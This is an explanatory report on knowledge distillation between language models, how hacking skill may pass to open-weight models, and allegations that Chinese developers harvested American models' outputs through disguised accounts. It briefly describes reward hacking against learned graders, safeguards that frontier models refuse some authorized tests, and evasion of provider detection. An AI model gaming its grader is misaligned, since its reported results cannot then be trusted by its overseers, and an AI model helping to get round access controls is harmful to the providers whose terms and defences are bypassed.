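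No one knows when open-weight models will match the strongest American models now on sale, though Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects them to catch up with today's best closed models in 2027. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reliably breaks into Zero Energy, which no open-weight model has yet done. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of real targets, but not in fully hardened ones. K3 had no confirmed successes on the same kind of test.

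## How does one model learn from another's outputs?

In distillation, a model called the student trains on the answers of a stronger model, called the teacher. The method works well for whatever the teacher's answers cover, and it works better the stronger the student already is. Hacking skill is harder to distill because American models refuse many of the prompts that matter most. But a developer can also train its model on practice tasks that a computer marks automatically, which requires no teacher.

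### Copying the teacher's probabilities

The term "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who wanted to compress large models into smaller ones that could be served cheaply to many users. They noted that an image classifier gives some probability to every possible label, and that the probabilities it gives to the wrong labels are informative. For example, it might give a picture of a BMW a very small probability of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller probability of being a carrot.

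The model first gives each label i a raw score z_i, then turns the scores into probabilities:

q_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

T is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. Raising it evens out the probabilities. Suppose a teacher scores a photo 5 for "car", 3 for "truck" and 0 for "carrot". At T = 1 the probabilities are 88%, 12% and 0.6%. At T = 2 they are 69%, 25% and 6%, so the relative scores of the wrong answers have more influence on training.

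Training then adjusts the student to minimize

L = −T² Σ_i p_i log q_i − λ log q_y

Here p_i and q_i are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at the same raised temperature. The last term, computed at T = 1, rewards the student for giving the correct label y a high probability, and its weight λ is small. The factor T² stops the first term from losing influence as the temperature rises.

Two students might both give "car" 69% at T = 2, but one gives "truck" 25% and "carrot" 6%, like the teacher, while the other gives "truck" 6% and "carrot" 25%. If the training data contain only the label "car", both students have the same loss. With the teacher's probabilities as the target, the loss −Σ p_i log q_i is 0.77 for the first student and 1.06 for the second, so training moves the second student's probabilities for "truck" and "carrot" toward the teacher's.

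Hinton and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. A small network made 146 errors when it learned from the labels alone and 74 when it also learned from a larger network's probabilities. The larger network made 67. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training data. After they corrected one setting that made it predict "3" too rarely, the small network recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the larger network's probabilities for images of other digits.

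### When only the text is available

Anyone who holds a model's weights can read off its probabilities. Customers of a closed model generally get only text, so, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post in an AI research newsletter, distillation in the 2015 sense is impossible through such a service. What people now call distillation is mostly fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, which minimizes

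L = −Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_<t)

where x is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and y_<t is everything before it. The loss is low if the student would probably have written the same answer. A token to which the student gave a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave a 1% chance adds 4.6.

This is closer to the original method than it looks, because the teacher picks each token at random according to its own probabilities. If a developer collects many answers to the same question, the average loss approaches −Σ p log q, which is the 2015 formula at T = 1 without the label term. A single answer gives a noisy estimate of the teacher's probabilities, and more answers improve it. In practice, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found in *OpenThoughts* that taking 16 or more answers per question gave significant gains, which they attributed to the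 larger dataset.

Early results were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 13 billion weights on as many as 150 million tokens, mostly conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the models did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, tidy style but very little of its knowledge.

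Narrow imitation worked much better than broad imitation. After training on about 6,000 synthetic examples of one kind of factual question, a model came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. Gudibande and colleagues also found that starting from a more capable base model helped far more than adding ChatGPT data. The next two years showed that they were too pessimistic about distillation in general, but both findings still matter for hacking.

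### Why reasoning traces are worth copying

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The trace often runs to thousands of words and contains the steps, checks and abandoned attempts. A student learns almost nothing about how to solve the next maths problem from the answer alone, which may be a single number.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed how much difference this makes. In January 2025 DeepSeek took 800,000 samples from its new reasoning model, R1, and fine-tuned smaller existing models on them, including several of Alibaba's Qwen models. These are the scores on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school maths competition:

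| Model | Weights | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% |

The largest student kept nine-tenths of the teacher's score with about a twentieth of its weights. Scores fell steeply below 14 billion weights, but even the smallest student beat GPT-4o, a much larger model without reasoning training, which scored 9.3%.

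DeepSeek also tried to get the same result without a teacher by putting a 32-billion-weight Qwen model through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. That model reached 47.0%, compared with 72.6% for the distilled student. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was economical and effective for small models, but that going beyond the state of the art might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

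Students improved quickly after that. By June 2025 Guha and colleagues had trained a 7-billion-weight student that scored 69.0% on the same exam. In their tests, DeepSeek's student of that size scored 51.3%. Their teacher was QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model that did worse than R1 on the target benchmarks but produced better students, so the strongest model is not always the best one to copy. According to Interconnects, a teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse, and working out how to use them is a research problem in itself.

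Developers now distil whole working sessions as well as maths solutions. For example, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, fine-tuned a 9-billion-weight Qwen model on material that its own, much larger MiMo models had generated. The Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, rose from 32.0 to 44.6. On AutomationBench, which tests office work across several applications, its score rose from 5.0% to 30.3%.

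Closed developers have responded by hiding the reasoning traces. Google stopped showing Gemini's, probably because it feared distillation, according to Interconnects. Hiding the traces protects less when a model works as an agent on a customer's machine. Every command must reach that machine to run, so the customer can record the full sequence of actions and results even if the reasoning stays hidden. For hacking, the commands that worked are a large part of what there is to learn.

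### The teacher as grader

In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own attempts and needs only a score for each. The method that DeepSeek used for R1, and that Xiaomi used for MiMo, has the model attempt each problem several times. If attempt i gets reward r_i, its "advantage" is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of all attempts at the same problem, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. (Xiaomi leaves out the division.) Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose one attempt in four succeeds, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The successful attempt then has an advantage of 1.73, and each of the others has −0.58. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

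For maths, a program can compare the answer with the known solution. A written report or the look of a website has no known solution, so developers have another model mark the attempts against a list of criteria. A strong closed model can do this through an ordinary account, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of using Claude in this way. The student trains on the scores, not the grader's words, so it is less likely to pick up the grader's phrasing. That would make this kind of distillation hard to spot by reading the student's output.

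A student model may learn to score well with a grading model without doing the task properly. DeepSeek avoided learned graders for R1's maths and coding problems for that reason. Developers can also use their own models as graders instead of foreign ones, as Xiaomi did. Grading took 12.7% of what Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for its larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

### Correcting the student's own attempts

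A student model trained only on a teacher's transcripts learns what to do after the teacher's moves, which are mostly good, but gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) gives this as a reason why imitation is not enough for a hacking agent, which has to recover from failed approaches that the teacher never tried.

On-policy distillation, which *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) set out early on, deals with this by having the student write the attempt and the teacher assess every token of it. A common form of the loss is

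L = Σ_t Σ_v q(v) log(q(v) / p(v))

where v runs over all the tokens that could come next, and q and p are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for v, given what the student has written so far. Where student and teacher agree, the loss is zero. A token to which the student gives 50% and the teacher 1% contributes about 2.

A teacher model that assesses every token gives more feedback than reinforcement learning typically does. An agent's attempt can run to more than 100,000 tokens, and reinforcement learning may give it only a single pass-or-fail score. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a single score provides a fixed amount of information per attempt, while the information from a teacher's assessment of every token grows with the attempt's length.

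The best-known comparison is in Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). An 8-billion-weight student that had learned from teacher-written answers scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation from the same starting point raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. The two kinds of distillation also work in sequence. In *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026), for example, the student learns first from the teacher's solutions and then from its own attempts.

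However, this method requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, which in practice means having the teacher's weights. A Chinese developer can use it with its own models or any open-weight model, but not with Claude through a customer account. Xiaomi uses it to merge several specialized versions of MiMo into one. So the most efficient form of distillation mainly helps skills spread from one open-weight model to another. A developer may need a long and expensive training run to teach a model a hacking skill, but once it publishes the weights, others can copy the skill for much less.

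### How much hacking skill comes with coding skill?

A hacking agent has to read unfamiliar code, run tools, interpret error messages and keep working for hours, and ordinary programming transcripts contain many examples of each. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) suggests that weaker open-weight models may already know the relevant security facts but struggle to plan and act on them. Irregular said much the same about Kimi K3. If they are right, general agent training supplies much of what these models lack.

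Xiaomi's results are the best recent evidence of how far a model can get by learning from another's outputs. The table compares Xiaomi's two models with three closed ones (Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol).

| Test | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 71.9 | 67.9 | 70.0 to 74.0 |
| CyberGym (triggering a known bug) | 94.0 | 95.1 | not reported |
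| ExploitBench (browser exploits) | 47.9 | 25.3 | 70.0 to 78.5 |
| ExploitGym (working exploits) | 17.8 | 6.0 | 22.1 to 30.3 |

Pro matches the closed models on long programming tasks but is well behind them at building exploits. Part of this difference may arise because the programming test overstates Pro's ability, since Pro trails on the newer Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it scores 34.9 and the closed models score 39.9 to 49.0. But that gap is smaller than the one on ExploitBench, so I think the table shows that coding skill only partly carries over to building exploits.

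Skill from other training does seem to carry over to exploiting bugs. Cybersecurity made up 4% of MiMo's reinforcement learning tasks, compared with 68% for coding, and the cyber tasks only required the model to trigger a known bug. Yet Pro scored 47.9 on ExploitBench, up from its predecessor's 16.6. Either the coding tasks helped or practice at triggering bugs made the model better at exploiting them, and Xiaomi reports no experiment that separates the two.

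Pro and Flash are equally good at triggering known bugs, but Pro, which has more than three times as many weights, is far better at turning bugs into exploits. Gudibande and colleagues' point about base models seems to apply here, although Xiaomi also spent more on Pro's reinforcement learning ($2.6 million, against $0.9 million for Flash).

### What a teacher's refusals hold back

A developer will have trouble getting transcripts of actual attacks from a closed model. *ExploitGym* (2026), the paper behind the benchmark, reports that in 88.2% of runs, the normal safeguards stopped the agent before it used any tools. In the rest, the agent looked around a little and made no progress towards an exploit. The safeguards also stop some legitimate work. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found that models such as GPT-5.4 refused two or three of every five authorized offensive tests.

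With Claude Fable, the developer would end up collecting answers from the older model that takes over blocked requests.

The missing transcripts matter because imitation works best on tasks the data cover. Hinton's student learned to recognize a digit it had never seen, but it had the teacher's full probabilities and only ten digits to learn. A developer with only text from a closed model has much less information from which to reconstruct exploit-writing. Refusals therefore probably keep a student from learning the later stages of an attack, such as turning a memory bug into control of a browser, while it still learns debugging, code review and general persistence. This fits the pattern in which Chinese models came closest to American ones at finding bugs and lagged most at exploiting them, but several other explanations fit it too, including that exploitation is harder.

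### Learning from tasks that a computer can mark

DeepSeek showed in R1's first stage that a large model can learn to reason without a teacher's solutions. It trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct answers and correct formatting. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Much of hacking suits this approach because success is easy to verify. A program can check whether the target crashed in the right place or whether the agent obtained administrator rights. Practice material is also plentiful. Xiaomi drew its cyber tasks from a public collection with tens of thousands of confirmed bugs. If those tasks cost as much to run as the others, they accounted for roughly $100,000 of the $2.6 million Xiaomi spent on Pro's reinforcement learning. That excludes the cost of preparing the tasks and training the base model.

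It is harder to reward a model properly for judging whether code is safe. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded only for correct verdicts on pieces of code. It drifted towards calling everything vulnerable, and in 31.7% of pairs it gave that verdict to both the flawed version and the repaired one. A reward that also covered the evidence and the type of flaw cut this to 19.0%. Giving the same answer every time is less likely to earn a reward when the model must produce a working exploit, so automatic marking may suit attack training better than some kinds of defensive training.

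Reinforcement learning is hard to start on tasks the model almost never solves. DeepSeek and Xiaomi gave their models 16 attempts per problem. A model that succeeds one time in ten will succeed at least once in about 81% of these groups of 16. A model that succeeds one time in a thousand will do so in only 1.6% of them, so almost all the computing goes to groups from which the model learns nothing. Kimi K3, which never achieved code execution in 41 browser tasks, would have faced this problem if Moonshot had rewarded it only for complete exploits.

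Examples help most here, but they need not come from an American model. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two general-purpose Chinese open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3, act as teachers by attempting capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the player has to recover a hidden string. They kept only transcripts in which the teacher had found the string, and ended up with 486. Training on these raised student models' scores by up to 9.9 percentage points on three benchmarks. The best student, with 32 billion weights, solved 31.9% of the puzzles on a single attempt, about as many as DeepSeek-V3.

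Many people have also written up how they solved such puzzles. Zhuo and colleagues found that giving the teachers these write-ups as hints raised their success rate by up to 64% in relative terms. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) turned the write-ups into simulated transcripts without running the puzzles. It reports that the resulting models matched the closed models of the time on such puzzles, which are much easier than attacks on real, up-to-date software.

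Xiaomi's results for its small model show most clearly how much each kind of training adds. The original Qwen model scored 5.7 on Xiaomi's test of triggering known bugs. Fine-tuning on MiMo's outputs raised the score to 31.3, and reinforcement learning on about 1,000 tasks then raised it to 47.0. Fine-tuning added more than reinforcement learning, but Xiaomi had trained MiMo, the teacher, for this kind of work, and the test used the same type of task as the training. A closed teacher that refused half the requests would have contributed less.

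None of this shows which mixture produced GLM-5.2 or the Kimi models. *CyberFactory* (2026), which uses public vulnerability records to build practice tasks in finding and patching flaws, notes that leading open-weight models have strong cyber skills but that their developers have not published a reproducible account of how they trained them.

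## Did Chinese developers train on American models' outputs?

Some did. Alibaba's researchers have described training small Qwen models on text from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o. American companies and officials also allege that six Chinese developers sent millions of requests to American models, hid who was asking, and trained their leading models on the answers. Much of this is probably true, but the accusers have published very little of their evidence, and the most detailed official document contains some wrong dates.

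To prove that a Chinese company trained a model on an American model's outputs, an accuser has to show that the company was behind the accounts that collected the outputs and that it used them for training. An American company can use its own records to show who was behind the accounts. It mostly has to infer the training from the prompts, because the training happens on someone else's computers.

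### OpenAI's memo about DeepSeek

OpenAI began raising the issue privately soon after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House select committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past OpenAI's defences. OpenAI also made the memo public (FDD, *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property*, 2026).

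The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes OpenAI as saying it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees developing ways around its access restrictions, including intermediaries that hid where requests came from. OpenAI also said it knew that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs automatically for distillation. OpenAI could see the accounts in its own records, but it would probably need another source to know what code DeepSeek's staff had written and why. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

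Mahmood, a policy analyst, said in written testimony to the same committee in April that Google, Anthropic and xAI had also accused Chinese companies of distilling their models in breach of their terms. Mahmood called R1 the product of the first highly publicized case, and cited a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data to improve it. "External data" could mean anything from outside the company, so the description is not an admission of distillation.

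### Anthropic's 16 million exchanges

Eleven days after OpenAI's memo, Anthropic published a more detailed accusation, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

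Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign to a company with "high confidence" by comparing internet addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the requests. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans.

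If Anthropic describes these matches accurately, they're strong evidence of who was behind the accounts. They would also show that the accounts broke Anthropic's rules, whatever their purpose, because Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

The evidence of purpose is more mixed. The most persuasive evidence is that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. A developer training a reasoning model needs such text in bulk, which ordinary customers rarely do. Other DeepSeek prompts asked Claude to grade answers, which a teacher model can do when another model is trained with reinforcement learning. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is weaker evidence, since many customers switch to a better model as soon as they can.

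Companies also send repetitive prompts for other reasons, such as comparing their own model with a competitor's, and programmers may just want help with their work. US agencies later said that MiniMax used Claude Code for software development, and some of the 13 million exchanges may have come from that. Anthropic reported that resellers mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Its totals therefore depend on how well it separated the two, and it gave no error margin.

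It also did not define an "exchange". A coding agent can send a hundred requests while working on one task. If MiniMax's agents did so and each request counted as an exchange, 13 million exchanges would represent 130,000 tasks.

Anthropic published one prompt that approximates the real ones. It asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give conclusions based on real data. Anthropic concedes that such a prompt may look harmless by itself, and says it recognized the campaigns because variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Outsiders can't see that pattern because Anthropic has kept the logs private. It may have good reasons, since publishing the logs could expose customers' data or show the developers how they were caught.

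Anthropic said the campaigns targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. It did not list hacking as a target. It said DeepSeek also used Claude to write politically acceptable answers to questions that Chinese censors consider sensitive.

### The letter about Alibaba

In April the White House made the same accusation in a memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns by mostly China-based actors (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Anthropic made its next accusation in a letter to two senators dated 10 June, which described its largest known case yet. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

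That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, or about 26 per account, which a busy human user could easily reach. If the accounts were about equally active, Anthropic could not have spotted them by volume alone and presumably looked for things they had in common.

Freifeld's article is based on a copy of the letter that Reuters had seen. It describes no technical evidence like that in the February report, so outsiders have less evidence for assessing the accusation. Alibaba had no comment, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

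Anthropic warned the senators that distillation would help China reach the level of Mythos Preview. But only selected organizations could use Mythos Preview during the campaign, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 four days after it ended, so the answers Alibaba allegedly collected probably came from weaker Claude models. The campaign targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning.

Anthropic had an interest in making this accusation. It had just filed confidentially to go public, and cheaper Chinese competitors were a risk to its business. In the letter, it asked for penalties on companies that distil its models and repeated its support for restrictions on chip exports. These interests are a reason to want independent evidence, but not to assume that Anthropic made up the numbers, since a false accusation in a letter to senators would be a serious risk for a company about to go public.

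### Could Kimi K3 have learned from Fable 5?

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions the day before Kratsios's post, according to Quartz (2026).

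Shopifreaks' *White House tech policy chief accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) adds that Kratsios described an internal Moonshot platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. Anthropic would have trouble seeing such a platform from its own side, so the claim may rest on intelligence or a human source. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, thanked Kratsios and called adversarial distillation industrial espionage. Her statement supports the accusation but doesn't confirm it from Anthropic's records. According to the article's headline, experts doubted the charge.

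Moonshot denied it. The company said that its own innovations were behind K3, according to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline.

Moonshot would have had very little time to train K3 on Fable 5's outputs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company released the model on 9 June, suspended it for everyone on 12 June after a US government order, and restored access on 1 July. The public could therefore use Fable 5 for about three days in June and 15 days in July before K3's launch.

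Fable 5 can't have shaped K3's initial training, because five weeks is too short to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch, but Moonshot could have used its answers in post-training. At the pace Anthropic alleges for Alibaba, Moonshot could have collected about 11.5 million exchanges in those 18 days. DeepSeek used 800,000 samples to distill R1 into smaller models, and Moonshot could have collected that many in little more than a day. It would then have had almost five weeks before launch to train on answers from June and test the result, but at most two weeks for answers from July.

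The accusation could therefore be true, but only if the distillation was a late addition to K3's post-training. "Distilled" and "for the development of" are loose enough to cover that, but they can also lead readers to think K3 is a copy of Fable 5, which the dates rule out.

Because of Fable's safeguards, some of the answers Moonshot allegedly collected may have come from the older Claude Opus 4.8, and K3 is unlikely to have learned to write exploits from Fable directly.

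### The September advisory and its dates

On 8 September, the FBI, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the American government's civilian cyber-defence agency, repeated the claim about K3 and made many others in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness.

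| Company | American models it allegedly distilled | When |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, to train R1 and V3 | late 2024 to mid-2025 |
| Moonshot | GPT-4o for Kimi K2, Fable 5 for Kimi K3, and many others | since at least mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5, to improve Qwen | late 2025 |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini, to improve M2 | late 2025 |
| StepFun | Claude and several GPT-5 models, to improve Step 4 | late 2025 to early 2026 |
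| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | by mid-2026 |

The last row matters most for hacking, because GPT-5.5 was one of the strongest hacking models of the spring. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) says the charge involves billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. If the charge is true, Z.ai had time to use those tokens in GLM-5.2's post-training, since OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about seven weeks before Z.ai launched GLM-5.2.

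The agencies call distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and say that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns indicate this. But scale alone can't establish it, because a company could collect billions of tokens from Claude and still owe most of its progress to other data and its own engineers.

China's state-run Global Times complained that the agencies had provided no evidence (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). However, the agencies did name models and periods, which anyone can compare with public release dates. The entry for DeepSeek is inconsistent with those dates. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But V3 came out on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025 (DeepSeek, 2025), and at least eight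 of the 12 American models had not been released by then.

DeepSeek released several updated versions of both models, so the agencies may have meant the whole family. The table shows the first version that came out after each American model.

| American model on the agencies' list | Released | Next version of V3 or R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | V3, 26 December 2024 |
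| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, 25 March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | early August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 |

This reading makes most of the list plausible, although six days is hardly enough time to train on Claude Sonnet 4's outputs and two weeks is tight for GPT-5's. It doesn't explain the dates, because Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 all came out after the alleged activity supposedly ended in mid-2025.

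(The other two entries are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not names that OpenAI has used for a public model. They may refer to versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.)

Moonshot's entry has problems too. The agencies list "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana" separately, but these are two names for the same Google model. They also list GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a licence allowing almost any use, so training on its outputs would not normally break OpenAI's terms.

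These mistakes weaken the advisory as evidence of which American model helped train which Chinese one, but they don't show that DeepSeek or Moonshot is innocent. It looks more like somebody merged model names from several sources or a longer period without checking them. The mistakes most weaken the claim about the original R1, since only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were clearly available in time to contribute to that model.

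The advisory's evidence may also overlap with the evidence in Anthropic's earlier reports. The White House had promised in April to share intelligence on distillation with American AI companies, and the agencies could have received information from those companies in return.

Like Anthropic, the agencies do not list hacking among the skills that DeepSeek and Moonshot collected. The skills they list for DeepSeek include legal work, creative writing and agentic functions, and those for Moonshot include software engineering and maths. The link to offensive cyber capability is indirect, through coding and agent skills.

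### What Chinese researchers have published themselves

The strongest evidence comes from two sets of Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed in 2026. The papers among them are publicly available.

The first review, in July, covered more than 80 academic papers and patents with links to the military. An analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, had examined over 60 of the papers. Reuters verified them and found about two dozen more cases.

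One paper came from Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. According to MyJoyOnline, the unit's researchers wanted a model that could work with sensitive military source code, but considered foreign models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run inside military networks. This distillation taught the model to summarize code, not to carry out cyberattacks.

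Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a model that classifies social media posts.

The review doesn't contain 80 cases of training on American outputs. One of its examples involves shrinking an image-processing model to run on a drone, and another involves running a target-recognition model on military hardware at sea. Reuters names no American model in either. Developers can distil their own models, and armies generally want small models that work when communications fail.

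Reuters' second review, in November, covered more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes three of the papers:

- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and built 10,750 bilingual examples. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
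- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models.
- In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. The plans helped train a smaller model to organize such work.

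Alibaba's paper is the most important because Alibaba is one of the six accused companies. It shows that the company trained at least some Qwen models on the outputs of American models. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, so this was probably unauthorized distillation unless Alibaba had permission or an exception applied. Whether university researchers broke the terms is less clear, because a model trained for an academic experiment may not count as a competing model.

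The papers describe training small or specialized models, in the first case on a few thousand examples. That is still far less than the American allegations, which involve training a flagship model on millions of exchanges. But a company that was hiding its accounts from Anthropic would be unlikely to publish a paper about it.

### How China has replied

The Chinese government first answered the accusation about Kimi K3 in July, when a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said that the American accusations "lack any actual evidence, have no legal backing" and amount to a double standard. The spokesperson also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a translation of the statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

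The ministry argued that Washington was ignoring the "extremely short interval" between American and Chinese releases, presumably meaning that Chinese companies wouldn't have had time to copy. For K3 and Fable 5, the interval is some evidence against the idea that K3 is mostly a copy, but not against more limited copying. A short interval can also be a sign of successful distillation, so it is weak evidence either way.

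After the September advisory, the ministry called the charges groundless. It described distillation as a common and neutral practice through which models learn from one another, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

CSET notes that the July reply flatly rejects the idea that Chinese companies distilled American models while also arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. A government can consistently deny that its companies did this and argue that it would be normal if they had, but the second argument makes the denial less convincing. The ministry also said only that the accusations lack evidence, which is narrower than denying that Moonshot ever trained on Claude's answers.

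In private, Chinese officials seem to have focused on whether distillation is legitimate. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended it as a standard technique, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. This account comes only from the American side.

The ministry is right that distillation is common and that American companies do it too. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* makes the same point, and adds that authors, artists and publishers are suing American AI companies over training data. But the ministry named no American company that had distilled a Chinese model. The comparison is also imperfect because many Chinese developers allow others to distill their models, as DeepSeek did in its licence for R1. The ministry's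 general defence of distillation doesn't answer the American complaint, which is about taking outputs in breach of the terms and disguising who took them.

Reuters reported a denial from only one of the accused companies, Moonshot. Most of the others gave no comment or did not respond. That isn't evidence of guilt, since companies facing possible sanctions often say as little as they can.

### What no outsider can check

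Anyone can download the Chinese models, but examining them doesn't settle the question because weights don't come with a list of the texts used to train them. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that an open-weight release can leave a model's data and development history undisclosed. Moonshot published K3's weights and code and described how it collected its training data, but it didn't release the data itself, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*.

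A model's behaviour is only weak evidence that its developer collected outputs directly from another model. If a Chinese model called itself Claude or repeated phrases Claude often uses, that would suggest its training data included text from Claude. But the web now contains a lot of that text, and a developer could pick it up without opening a Claude account. A model trained only on Claude's grades of answers, and not on text Claude wrote, might show no such signs.

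To check the claim that Chinese developers trained on American models' outputs, an auditor would need the American companies' private logs, to see who asked for what, and the Chinese companies' private training data, to see whether it contains the answers. With complete logs but no training data, the auditor couldn't tell whether Moonshot used Claude's answers to train K3, to test it or to help its programmers.

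A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason for China's progress. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations disagreed. They said it was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, but did not dispute that it had happened.

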